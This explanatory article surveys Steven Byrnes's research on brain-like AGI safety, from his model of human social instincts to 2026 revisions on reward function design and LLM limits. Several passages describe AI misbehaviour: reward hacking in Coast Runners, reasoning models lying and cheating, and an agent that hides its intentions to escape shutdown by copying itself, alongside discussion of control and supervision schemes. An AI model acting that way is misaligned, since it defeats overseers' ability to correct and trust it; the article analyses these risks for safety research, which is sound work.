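Suppose Rita makes a remark about politics that implies her listener is stupid. The listener is hurt, even though his brainstem has no concept of Rita, politics or stupidity. In the cake example, taste supplied the innate signal that trained the Thought Assessor, but no sense organ detects contempt. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. He admits that if it has no solution, it may be right to reject learning from scratch, so his research on social instincts also tests his neuroscience.

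Byrnes uses goslings as a simple practice case. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, they become attached to a conspicuous object, normally their mother, though it can be a boot or a box. He suggests that a crude innate detector finds something roughly mother-like and trains a dedicated Thought Assessor to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. The training would then stop permanently, and the gosling would find it rewarding to stay near that object. He considers this plausible but has not read enough of the research to know whether it is right.

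In 2022, Byrnes guessed that human social instincts rely on a "little glimpse of empathy", which he renamed "transient empathetic simulation" in July 2024. A person learns to associate being punched in the stomach with cringing. Thinking of somebody else being punched activates part of the same pattern in the cortex, so it produces a weaker cringe signal. The Steering Subsystem could use that signal as evidence of the other person's feelings and trigger a kind or cruel response.

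Byrnes based this guess mainly on introspection and on being unable to think of another way to build most social instincts within his model. Two difficulties remained. The Steering Subsystem would have to distinguish an echo of someone else's pain from an expectation of one's own, and learning should gradually eliminate the observer's cringe because no blow followed it.

### The 2024 circuit, signal by signal

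Byrnes proposed a more complete answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (November 2024). The problem had puzzled him since 2019. His examples feature a boss named Zoe. In one, she walks up to a daydreaming employee, looks him in the eye and seems pleased.

Innate circuits in his brainstem detect a face and eye contact. They switch on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). They also trigger a reflex that turns his head and eyes towards Zoe and forces his attention onto her. The daydream ends, and the thought in his cortex is now about Zoe.

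The flag also briefly withdraws the cortex's attention from his own bodily sensations. Normally, the parts of the cortex that model bodily feelings have to match the signals from his body. Without that constraint, they settle into whatever state best fits the rest of the thought. Because that thought is about Zoe, they represent, for a fraction of a second, how she seems to feel.

A short-term predictor takes this state as input. Over many years, it has learned to predict the employee's own pleasure and displeasure from the cortex's model of his feelings, and it now signals pleasure. Because the flag is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the pleasure as Zoe's. The predictor learns only while the employee is attending to his own body, so it does not unlearn this response even though his actual mood doesn't match it. The flag and the pause in learning deal with both difficulties left over from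 the thirteenth post.

His own feelings may be quite different. If he usually finds conversations with Zoe stressful, another predictor, which relies on visual information, will learn to raise his physiological arousal whenever she approaches. His Steering Subsystem can then register his stress and her good mood at the same time.

Two more signals determine how her pleasure affects him. A "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" parameter gives her pleasure positive valence for him if he regards her as a friend and negative valence if he regards her as an enemy. The strength of the effect depends on how much his arousal jumps when he notices her, because that jump tracks how much is at stake in the encounter.

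The resulting reward strengthens whatever thought is active, as the taste of cake did. Since Zoe is looking at him, she is probably thinking about him. These rewards often come when someone is pleased with him in particular, so he comes to want approval as well as other people's happiness. Byrnes concluded that one circuit could produce both compassion and the desire for admiration, which he had earlier treated as a separate drive. He also changed his mind about whose admiration people want. He had thought it depended on how much they admire the other person, but now thinks it depends on how important the interaction feels.

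### Evidence and guesswork

Byrnes calls the innate detectors and short-term predictors "rock-solid in my mind". He feels fairly good about the attention mechanism but describes the particular social instincts as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

The strongest experimental support is for the general idea that small groups of cells in the hypothalamus control social behaviour. For example, Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company. Animals probably also detect members of their own species innately, since nearly all treat their own kind differently. Recordings show that activity in the locus coeruleus, a tiny brainstem nucleus that controls arousal, can rise and fall within half a second, which is fast enough for the role Byrnes gives it.

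Nobody has located the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. Byrnes guesses that it is in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. In the comments on a later post, *Social drives 2* (November 2025), he wrote that to his knowledge the friend and enemy neurons are "not yet known to science". He infers that they exist by analogy with the hunger system, in which one group of neurons is active when an animal is hungry, another is active when it is full, and each inhibits the other. He offers no direct evidence that the brain withdraws attention from bodily sensations, which is the core step in his solution to the symbol grounding problem, and he has no firm view on how it would do so.

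In experiments, rats will choose the arm of a maze that helps another rat, and will free a trapped rat if they feel friendly towards it. But Byrnes points out that they might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding, without simulating its feelings. He suggests that experimenters find the brain's innate face detector, trace where its signals go, and study the cells there one group at a time. His model also implies that people with low arousal care more about status relative to compassion, but he had not checked whether they do.

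### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes explored the circuit's effects on everyday life in *Social drives 1* and its sequel, both published in November 2025. He divided the circuit's output into four kinds of reward.

| | The other person is not thinking about me | The other person is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: wanting friends to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting friends to think well of me |
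| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights with enemies |

These rewards can come from thought alone, which is unusual in artificial reinforcement learning. Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why the brain works this way. An innate circuit can detect a spider in view but not one that has crawled out of sight. If only visible spiders triggered a penalty, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. In the brain, according to Byrnes, learned predictors feed into the reward function, so believing that a spider is nearby also triggers the penalty. Thinking about a distant friend in pain can be unpleasant for the same reason.

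Sympathy Reward motivates people to relieve suffering, but it also gives them a reason to look away, or to persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, unimportant or really fine. It could even motivate someone to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually prevents such things. He also traces pride, status-seeking, obedience to social norms, lying and flattery to it. He imagines that some people picture themselves through others' eyes 10,000 times a day for the small rewards this brings. The habit gives them some reason to behave well even when they are sure nobody will find out, although he thinks this influence may be very small.

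One reader objected that Approval Reward could sustain the punishment of people who break norms but could not start it, because nobody would expect approval for punishing others until punishment was already a familiar sign of caring about a norm. Byrnes accepted the point and proposed an earlier stage. If two sisters want different dinners, each makes the other's evening worse, and they may come to treat each other as enemies. Onlookers learn that anger signals disapproval, and people can then use anger to show which norms they support. Byrnes had not worked out how the conflict would lead the sisters to treat each other as enemies instead of friends.

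Another reader, commenting on *Social drives 1*, questioned the setting itself. People can feel more threatened by a close friend's success than by a stranger's, and can feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier. Byrnes's revised account of envy could explain the first case. For the second, he could appeal to his view that the same person may seem a friend one moment and an enemy the next, depending on what one notices about them. But unless researchers can measure the setting independently, they can only infer it from the reactions it is supposed to explain.

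The circuit suggests a simple design for a Social-instinct AGI, in which programmers fix the parameter at "friend" so that spite never arises. Byrnes doubts it would be so easy, because the AGI would read other people's feelings through its own and might not recognise a major human emotion that it lacked. He thinks programmers might have to include spite at a very low level, or only during training. In 2022 he had worried that removing one drive might damage another, and the circuit gave him a specific way this could happen.

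### Reception and self-assessment

The theory's most prominent advocate has been Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that the brain evolved many specialised training signals. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he calls Byrnes's work a "remarkable synthesis" and adds further evidence. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is expected if those regions contain detailed evolved instructions while the cortex learns, though the finding doesn't show what the instructions are. Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own compartments of a learning centre, which fits the idea of many separate Thought Assessors.

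Research on songbirds bears more directly on Byrnes's claim about rewards. A young bird memorises an older bird's song, and its dopamine neurons then respond to how closely each practice note matches that song. The reward therefore depends on something the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals.

Marblestone considers the theory "far from validated in its details". He thinks testing it properly would require very large brain-mapping projects and probably take more than a few years. He also notes that if LLMs can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, the theory will contribute little to AI safety.

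Byrnes was more satisfied with his progress on social instincts in 2024, which he described as "lots!!" in his *My AGI safety research* review of 31 December 2024. For 2025, he planned to return to the larger question of how to make an AGI safe and beneficial, and to take up social instincts again after that. About a year after publishing the November 2024 proposal, he wrote that it was when he got his "foot in the door", and that he was now filling in gaps rather than facing a complete mystery.

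## The revisions from December 2025 to 2026

On 23 January 2026, Byrnes announced his first large revision of the series in eighteen months. When he wrote the original in early 2022, AI researchers took it for granted that a program trained on a reward would exploit any loophole in it. Chatbots then became popular, and they usually do what their users mean. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* had last spoken to him in August 2025, and returned after finding that the coding agent Claude Code had become surprisingly capable while remaining friendly and open to correction. LLMs are officially outside the subject of the series, but Byrnes wrote that he kept having to mention them in more and more places. Much of the new material explains why their good behaviour does not show that brain-like AGI would be safe.

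### Imitation as the source of good behaviour

The explanation comes from *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay Byrnes published in June 2025. It begins with where an AI gets its competence. Byrnes says that when an LLM writes part of a skilful plan, 99 per cent of the explanation is that humans would write something similar in that situation. A brain-like AGI, he says, would write it because it wants to carry out the plan, and it would want to because of its past and present rewards.

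In pretraining, the first stage of its training, an LLM learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. A model that has learned to predict the letter "a" at some point in a passage will also output "a" there. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and thinks nothing in the brain works that way. A person listening to speech learns to expect certain sounds, but speaking requires commands to the mouth, and there is no straightforward way to turn those expectations into commands. People do imitate each other, but only when they want to. Someone might take up skateboarding because a person he admires does it, and avoid it if a person he despises does.

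When people are kind in internet text, their kindness is seldom part of a plot, so an LLM that imitates this text is mostly kind without plotting anything. Developers then use people's ratings of the LLM's answers to favour helpful patterns over grumpy or incoherent ones, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In June 2025 Byrnes agreed with most alignment researchers that LLMs were generally not hiding plans to betray their users.

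He supports the figure of 99 per cent with invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained model might produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and a pretrained one with a probability of 0.1 per cent. RLHF might raise this to 1 per cent, and further reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30 per cent. Pretraining then accounts for about 156 doublings of the probability and later training for about 8, so pretraining's share is 95 per cent. But the count includes the doublings a model needs just to write sentences instead of noise. The last eight raise the probability of finding the proof from 0.1 to 30 per cent, so they matter more to what LLMs can do than their share suggests.

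Byrnes expects the final stage of training to make LLMs less trustworthy. It rewards success by any means, which favours lying and cheating. He cites users' reports that the newer "reasoning" models do more of both. Developers can fix tests that reward cheating, but he does not know whether they can eliminate the problem. If reinforcement learning became the source of most of an LLM's competence, he would lose his reason for trusting it.

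### Whether alignment methods would transfer

A brain-like AGI would not learn by this kind of imitation. In Byrnes's example, it sees a man named Ahmed standing in a queue and learns that people in the queue get ice cream, but it has no reason to join them unless it already wants ice cream. Most people watching Ahmed would also feel some sympathy or pressure to fit in, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. An AGI without those drives would treat people's feelings as more information to use. Byrnes expects it to act kindly while that is useful and to turn on people when it gets the chance.

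He argues that RLHF could not fix this, because it only selects among behaviours that pretraining has already produced. Developers penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained state. If they optimise too hard for high ratings, the model produces nonsense that scores well, such as the word "bean" repeated. A brain-like AGI would have to build all its behaviour from reward, so its programmers could not limit the optimisation in this way. Its learning algorithm would also be far more powerful than today's, and Byrnes expects the AGI to pursue a strange goal competently.

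The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose views Byrnes had paraphrased in the essay, disagreed in the comments. He accepted that LLMs and reinforcement-learning agents can differ greatly from an alignment perspective. But he expected many or most of the techniques he thinks about to work on both, including RLHF, interpretability and control (safeguards intended to work even if an AI is misaligned). He also thought developers would probably move gradually from one kind to the other, for example by using an LLM as a component. Such a hybrid would inherit some human behaviour from its LLM, so Byrnes's sharp contrast would not apply.

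Byrnes has a good answer on RLHF but weaker ones on control and interpretability. Control does not depend on where an AI's motives come from, and in January 2026 he acknowledged that control researchers want the same kind of secure sandbox that he does. In the same revision, he replied to people who had told him that interpretability would be enough to make brain-like AGI safe. He argued that some learned knowledge may be impossible to describe, such as the thousands of unspoken habits of a charismatic salesperson. Even if researchers could understand any one concept through careful study, the AGI would have millions. It would also keep learning, so researchers would have to keep pausing it to check again, and a less careful company that let its AGI run would overtake them. Byrnes still wants interpretability as one part of a plan. He and Greenblatt disagree more about how much it would help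 than about whether it would transfer.

Continual learning also underlies his objection to having a weaker, trusted AI supervise a stronger one. If the stronger AI had spent six months working out a strategy for a new company, each of its decisions would depend on what it had learned in that time. The supervisor could not judge even a small sample of them without redoing most of the work.

### Why reinforcement learning looks manageable today

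In January 2026, Byrnes changed the title of the tenth post from *The alignment problem* to *The technical alignment problem* and replied to another objection, that it is odd for researchers to have published thousands of impressive results in reinforcement learning if Goodhart's law is so hard to escape. He attributes these results to what he calls "the usual agent debugging loop". Researchers train an agent and see what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. For example, an agent playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners piled up points by spinning in circles while on fire. Its programmers could add waypoints along the course to the reward function, or remove the objects it was circling to collect.

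Byrnes expects this method to keep working for a while. He argues that it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee that its programmers might switch it off or edit it. The agent would prepare for this, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide its intentions and behave well until it had copied itself somewhere its programmers could not reach. Until then, the programmers would see better demonstrations and higher profits, even if nobody had made progress on alignment.

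The argument is consistent with the success of reinforcement learning so far, so that success is weak evidence against it. Researchers could learn more from experiments in which an agent knows that they plan to change its goals and has some way to prevent the change.

In January 2026, Byrnes rewrote the passage on what he calls "consequentialist" preferences, meaning preferences about the future state of the world. He uses the term especially for preferences about the distant future, because money and influence take time to produce results. An agent without such preferences has no reason to resist correction, since it doesn't care about what happens afterwards. But Byrnes argues that an AGI with none would accomplish little, and another company would soon build one that had them. He also argues that a powerful AGI need not have only such preferences, since humans have a mixture and human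 societies still invented science and built a global economy.

*Foom & Doom 2* gives this as one reason why Byrnes is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to care almost exclusively about outcomes. A commenter said this misread Yudkowsky and raised a different problem. An AGI that merely dislikes committing murder itself might build a successor without that dislike, while an AGI that wants more people to live would give its successor the same goal. Byrnes suggested, only as a toy example, that an AGI could want a certain person to remain in power continuously. It would have a reason to pass this preference on, and it could not satisfy the preference by locking the person up now and returning power later.

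Another addition, in the twelfth post, argues that designers can achieve only a limited amount through training. Researchers who use reinforcement learning normally choose the environment in which an agent learns. The designers of a brain-like AGI could choose only its "childhood environment", because it would continue to learn after they released it into the real world. Byrnes compares them to parents whose grown children move to a distant city and find that other habits and beliefs suit them better. As a starting point, he recommends mostly forgetting about the childhood environment and assuming that the AGI's eventual behaviour will depend on its reward function and the real world. In 2022 he had worried about how to give a Social-instinct AGI a careful upbringing, but in the new passage he puts less weight on upbringing and more on the reward function.

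### Reward function design

In the January revision, Byrnes argues that desires such as those for friendship and justice come from the hypothalamus and brainstem, as hunger does. He is arguing against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent AGI would reason its way to good values. A senior funder of AI safety work once told him confidently that such desires come from reason alone. Byrnes cites cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting as well as aggression. He also gives the example of MuZero, a program that learns to play games by model-based reinforcement learning. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never start to pursue justice.

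Byrnes rewrote the surrounding section in June 2026 to address a problem in his earlier account of the hunger striker. If the wish for food and the wish for freedom both come from innate drives, it is unclear why the person plans ahead only in support of the wish for freedom, for instance by making promises that will be hard to break. Byrnes answers that planning to control oneself requires thinking about oneself, which people strongly associate with how they look to others. In his account, such thoughts trigger pride and other social instincts, giving these an advantage over hunger. This connects willpower to his theory of social drives, but it is an explanation after the fact, and he offers no experiment that would test it.

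In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes called for a new research field because he thinks motives ultimately depend on rewards. He also published an introduction to his own ideas, *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025). He argues that researchers have always been much more interested in how to maximise a reward function than in what the function should be. Byrnes wants to find dozens of ideas to add to the few that exist, which include rewards for curiosity, extra rewards that guide an agent towards a goal, and methods for inferring a reward function from behaviour.

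Byrnes is particularly interested in "non-behaviorist" rewards, which he added to the tenth post in April 2025. These depend partly on what the agent is thinking, whereas behaviorist rewards, such as a reward for winning at chess, depend only on what the agent does or on the state of the world. He believes that behaviorist rewards always produce dangerously misaligned AGIs, because an agent earns the same reward for avoiding getting caught as for avoiding bad actions. The social drives in his model of the brain are non-behaviorist.

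Rewarding an AGI for its thoughts, as non-behaviourist rewards do, is not enough to make it safe. Curiosity is one such reward, and Byrnes thinks it makes the problem worse. But he is encouraged that programmers will be able to write the reward function themselves, whereas evolution could shape human behaviour only by selecting the drives behind it. He guesses that the genome creates compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of readable code, though nobody knows what those lines would be.

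### Changes to the list of open problems

The January 2026 version of the last post includes an eighth research programme, reward function design. Two of the original seven entries also differ from the 2022 text.

| Programme | May 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function design | Not listed | 4 stars, or 5 for work aimed at alignment |
| Checking Byrnes's neuroscience | 4 stars | 3 stars |
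| Extending concepts to edge cases | 5 stars; success would provide at least much of what Controlled AGI needs | 5 stars; success would be "real progress" towards Controlled AGI |

Byrnes names only the new programme in the post's changelog. He describes the changes up to July 2024 as minor, and his entry for January 2026 includes "miscellaneous other smaller edits". He made the other two changes between May 2022 and January 2026. A changelog like this helps readers find new sections and admitted errors, but an author may not think to record a lower rating or a more cautious phrase.

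The stars measure only Byrnes's enthusiasm, so the lower rating does not indicate a change in his confidence in his neuroscience. He retreats more clearly in the new wording on edge cases, where he expects less from solving a problem for which he still has no great ideas.

He also updated the funding figures. In 2022 he estimated that technical AGI safety received tens of millions of dollars a year. In the new version he cites about $150 million a year for AGI safety as a whole, based on data through 2024, and says that almost all of it goes to work on LLMs and governance. He thinks technical alignment research unrelated to LLMs probably gets well under 1 per cent of that, which would be less than $1.5 million a year.

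Other edits make the theory easier to follow. In January, Byrnes added an introduction to the fifth post's model of long-term prediction because many readers had struggled with it. In June, he rewrote that post's account of valence and reinforcement learning. These edits replaced the post's July 2024 version.

### The limits of LLMs

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes traces his disagreement with most of his field to a single premise he does not share, that LLMs will scale to superintelligence. He estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance focus on LLMs. In the revised tenth post, he argues that imitation makes LLMs better behaved but also limits what they can do. In his view, they cannot really figure things out "beyond the human distribution", as human societies can.

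Two mathematical results from later in 2026 are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of that claim. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, for any fixed ε > 0, n points in a plane have fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

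A column for the Mathematical Association of America, *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* (2026), points out that the model used ideas mathematicians had already explored. Its contribution was to start from the assumption that Erdős was wrong and keep applying known methods until one worked. But the column says a graduate student who had done this would now be a celebrity. Human mathematicians also build on known methods, so using them here does not make the discovery less new.

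The second result concerns the Jacobian conjecture that if a function built from polynomials stretches or shrinks volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial function can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample from work with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

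LLMs have gone beyond the human distribution, if that means discovering things that no human has discovered. Byrnes's fuller argument in *Foom & Doom 2* requires open-ended progress like that of human societies, which generate ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them without any fixed limit. He argues that an LLM can build on its discoveries only within the text it can consider at one time, or when its developers retrain it. One proof, however difficult, does not show that an LLM can keep building on its discoveries for years. But Byrnes does not say how much accumulated progress would prove him wrong, so the fuller argument is harder to test.

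Byrnes also doubts that LLMs can invent new kinds of AI. Researchers could test a small part of this claim by asking an LLM to invent a training method as good as one that people recently developed and the LLM has not seen. If the LLM already knew about that method, a good result would not show that it could have invented the method itself.

Byrnes's own example is one system that, over several years and with no human help, writes a business plan, founds a company and increases its revenue to a billion dollars a year. In January 2026 he wrote that LLMs fell "wildly, comically short" of this. He suggested that if humans were like LLMs, they could do parts of the work but would need angels to step in repeatedly, assign tasks and keep the project on course. The example is clearer than the phrase about the human distribution, but testing the whole task would take years.

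In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to his April 2023 essay on the possibility that LLMs would plateau. He stood by the essay but regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that chess engines continue to improve but are not going to take over the world, and that LLMs might likewise keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter more.

One reader replied that hardly anyone expects LLMs to reach AGI in their original form, and that the obvious route is to add reinforcement learning in many varied environments. Byrnes said he already counted such systems as LLMs. He expects them always to be worse than humans at the research needed to invent a new kind of AI, and to help with it only as existing software tools do. This position is firmer than in the July 2024 text of his first post, *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, where he answered "probably not" to the narrower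 question of whether researchers could reach AGI by enlarging existing models without any important new ideas. He has never published a full case against LLMs becoming superintelligent and does not plan to.

His warning about safety depends less on this prediction than his forecast does. In *Foom & Doom 2* he says he is not very confident that LLMs will fall short of AGI, and he supports work on the possibility that they won't. He expects that if LLMs reach AGI, reinforcement learning will determine more of their behaviour and continual learning will change their goals. They would then lose the features that make today's LLMs relatively safe. They might also invent brain-like AGI themselves.

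### The forecast and the threat

In January 2026, Byrnes added a forecast that superintelligent brain-like AGI would arrive in 5 to 25 years, or roughly 2031 to 2051, though he said it might take less or more time. In 2022 he had written that researchers might well build brain-like AGI within a decade or two. He repeated the 2026 forecast in June, explaining that he assumes AI research will continue more or less as usual. If LLMs turn out to be better at inventing new kinds of AI than he expects, brain-like AGI could arrive sooner.

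In June 2026 Byrnes added a section to the first post explaining that he regards brain-like AGI as a threat to prepare for. The section corrects many people's assumption that he must be enthusiastic about brain-like AGI because he has devoted his career to its safety. He compares himself to people who work on earthquake safety, who do not love earthquakes, rather than to people who work on rocket engine safety, who often love rockets. "Honestly, I expect that brain-like AGI will probably kill us all," he writes, though he adds that readers who disagree still have good reason to look for safety problems and ways to reduce them.
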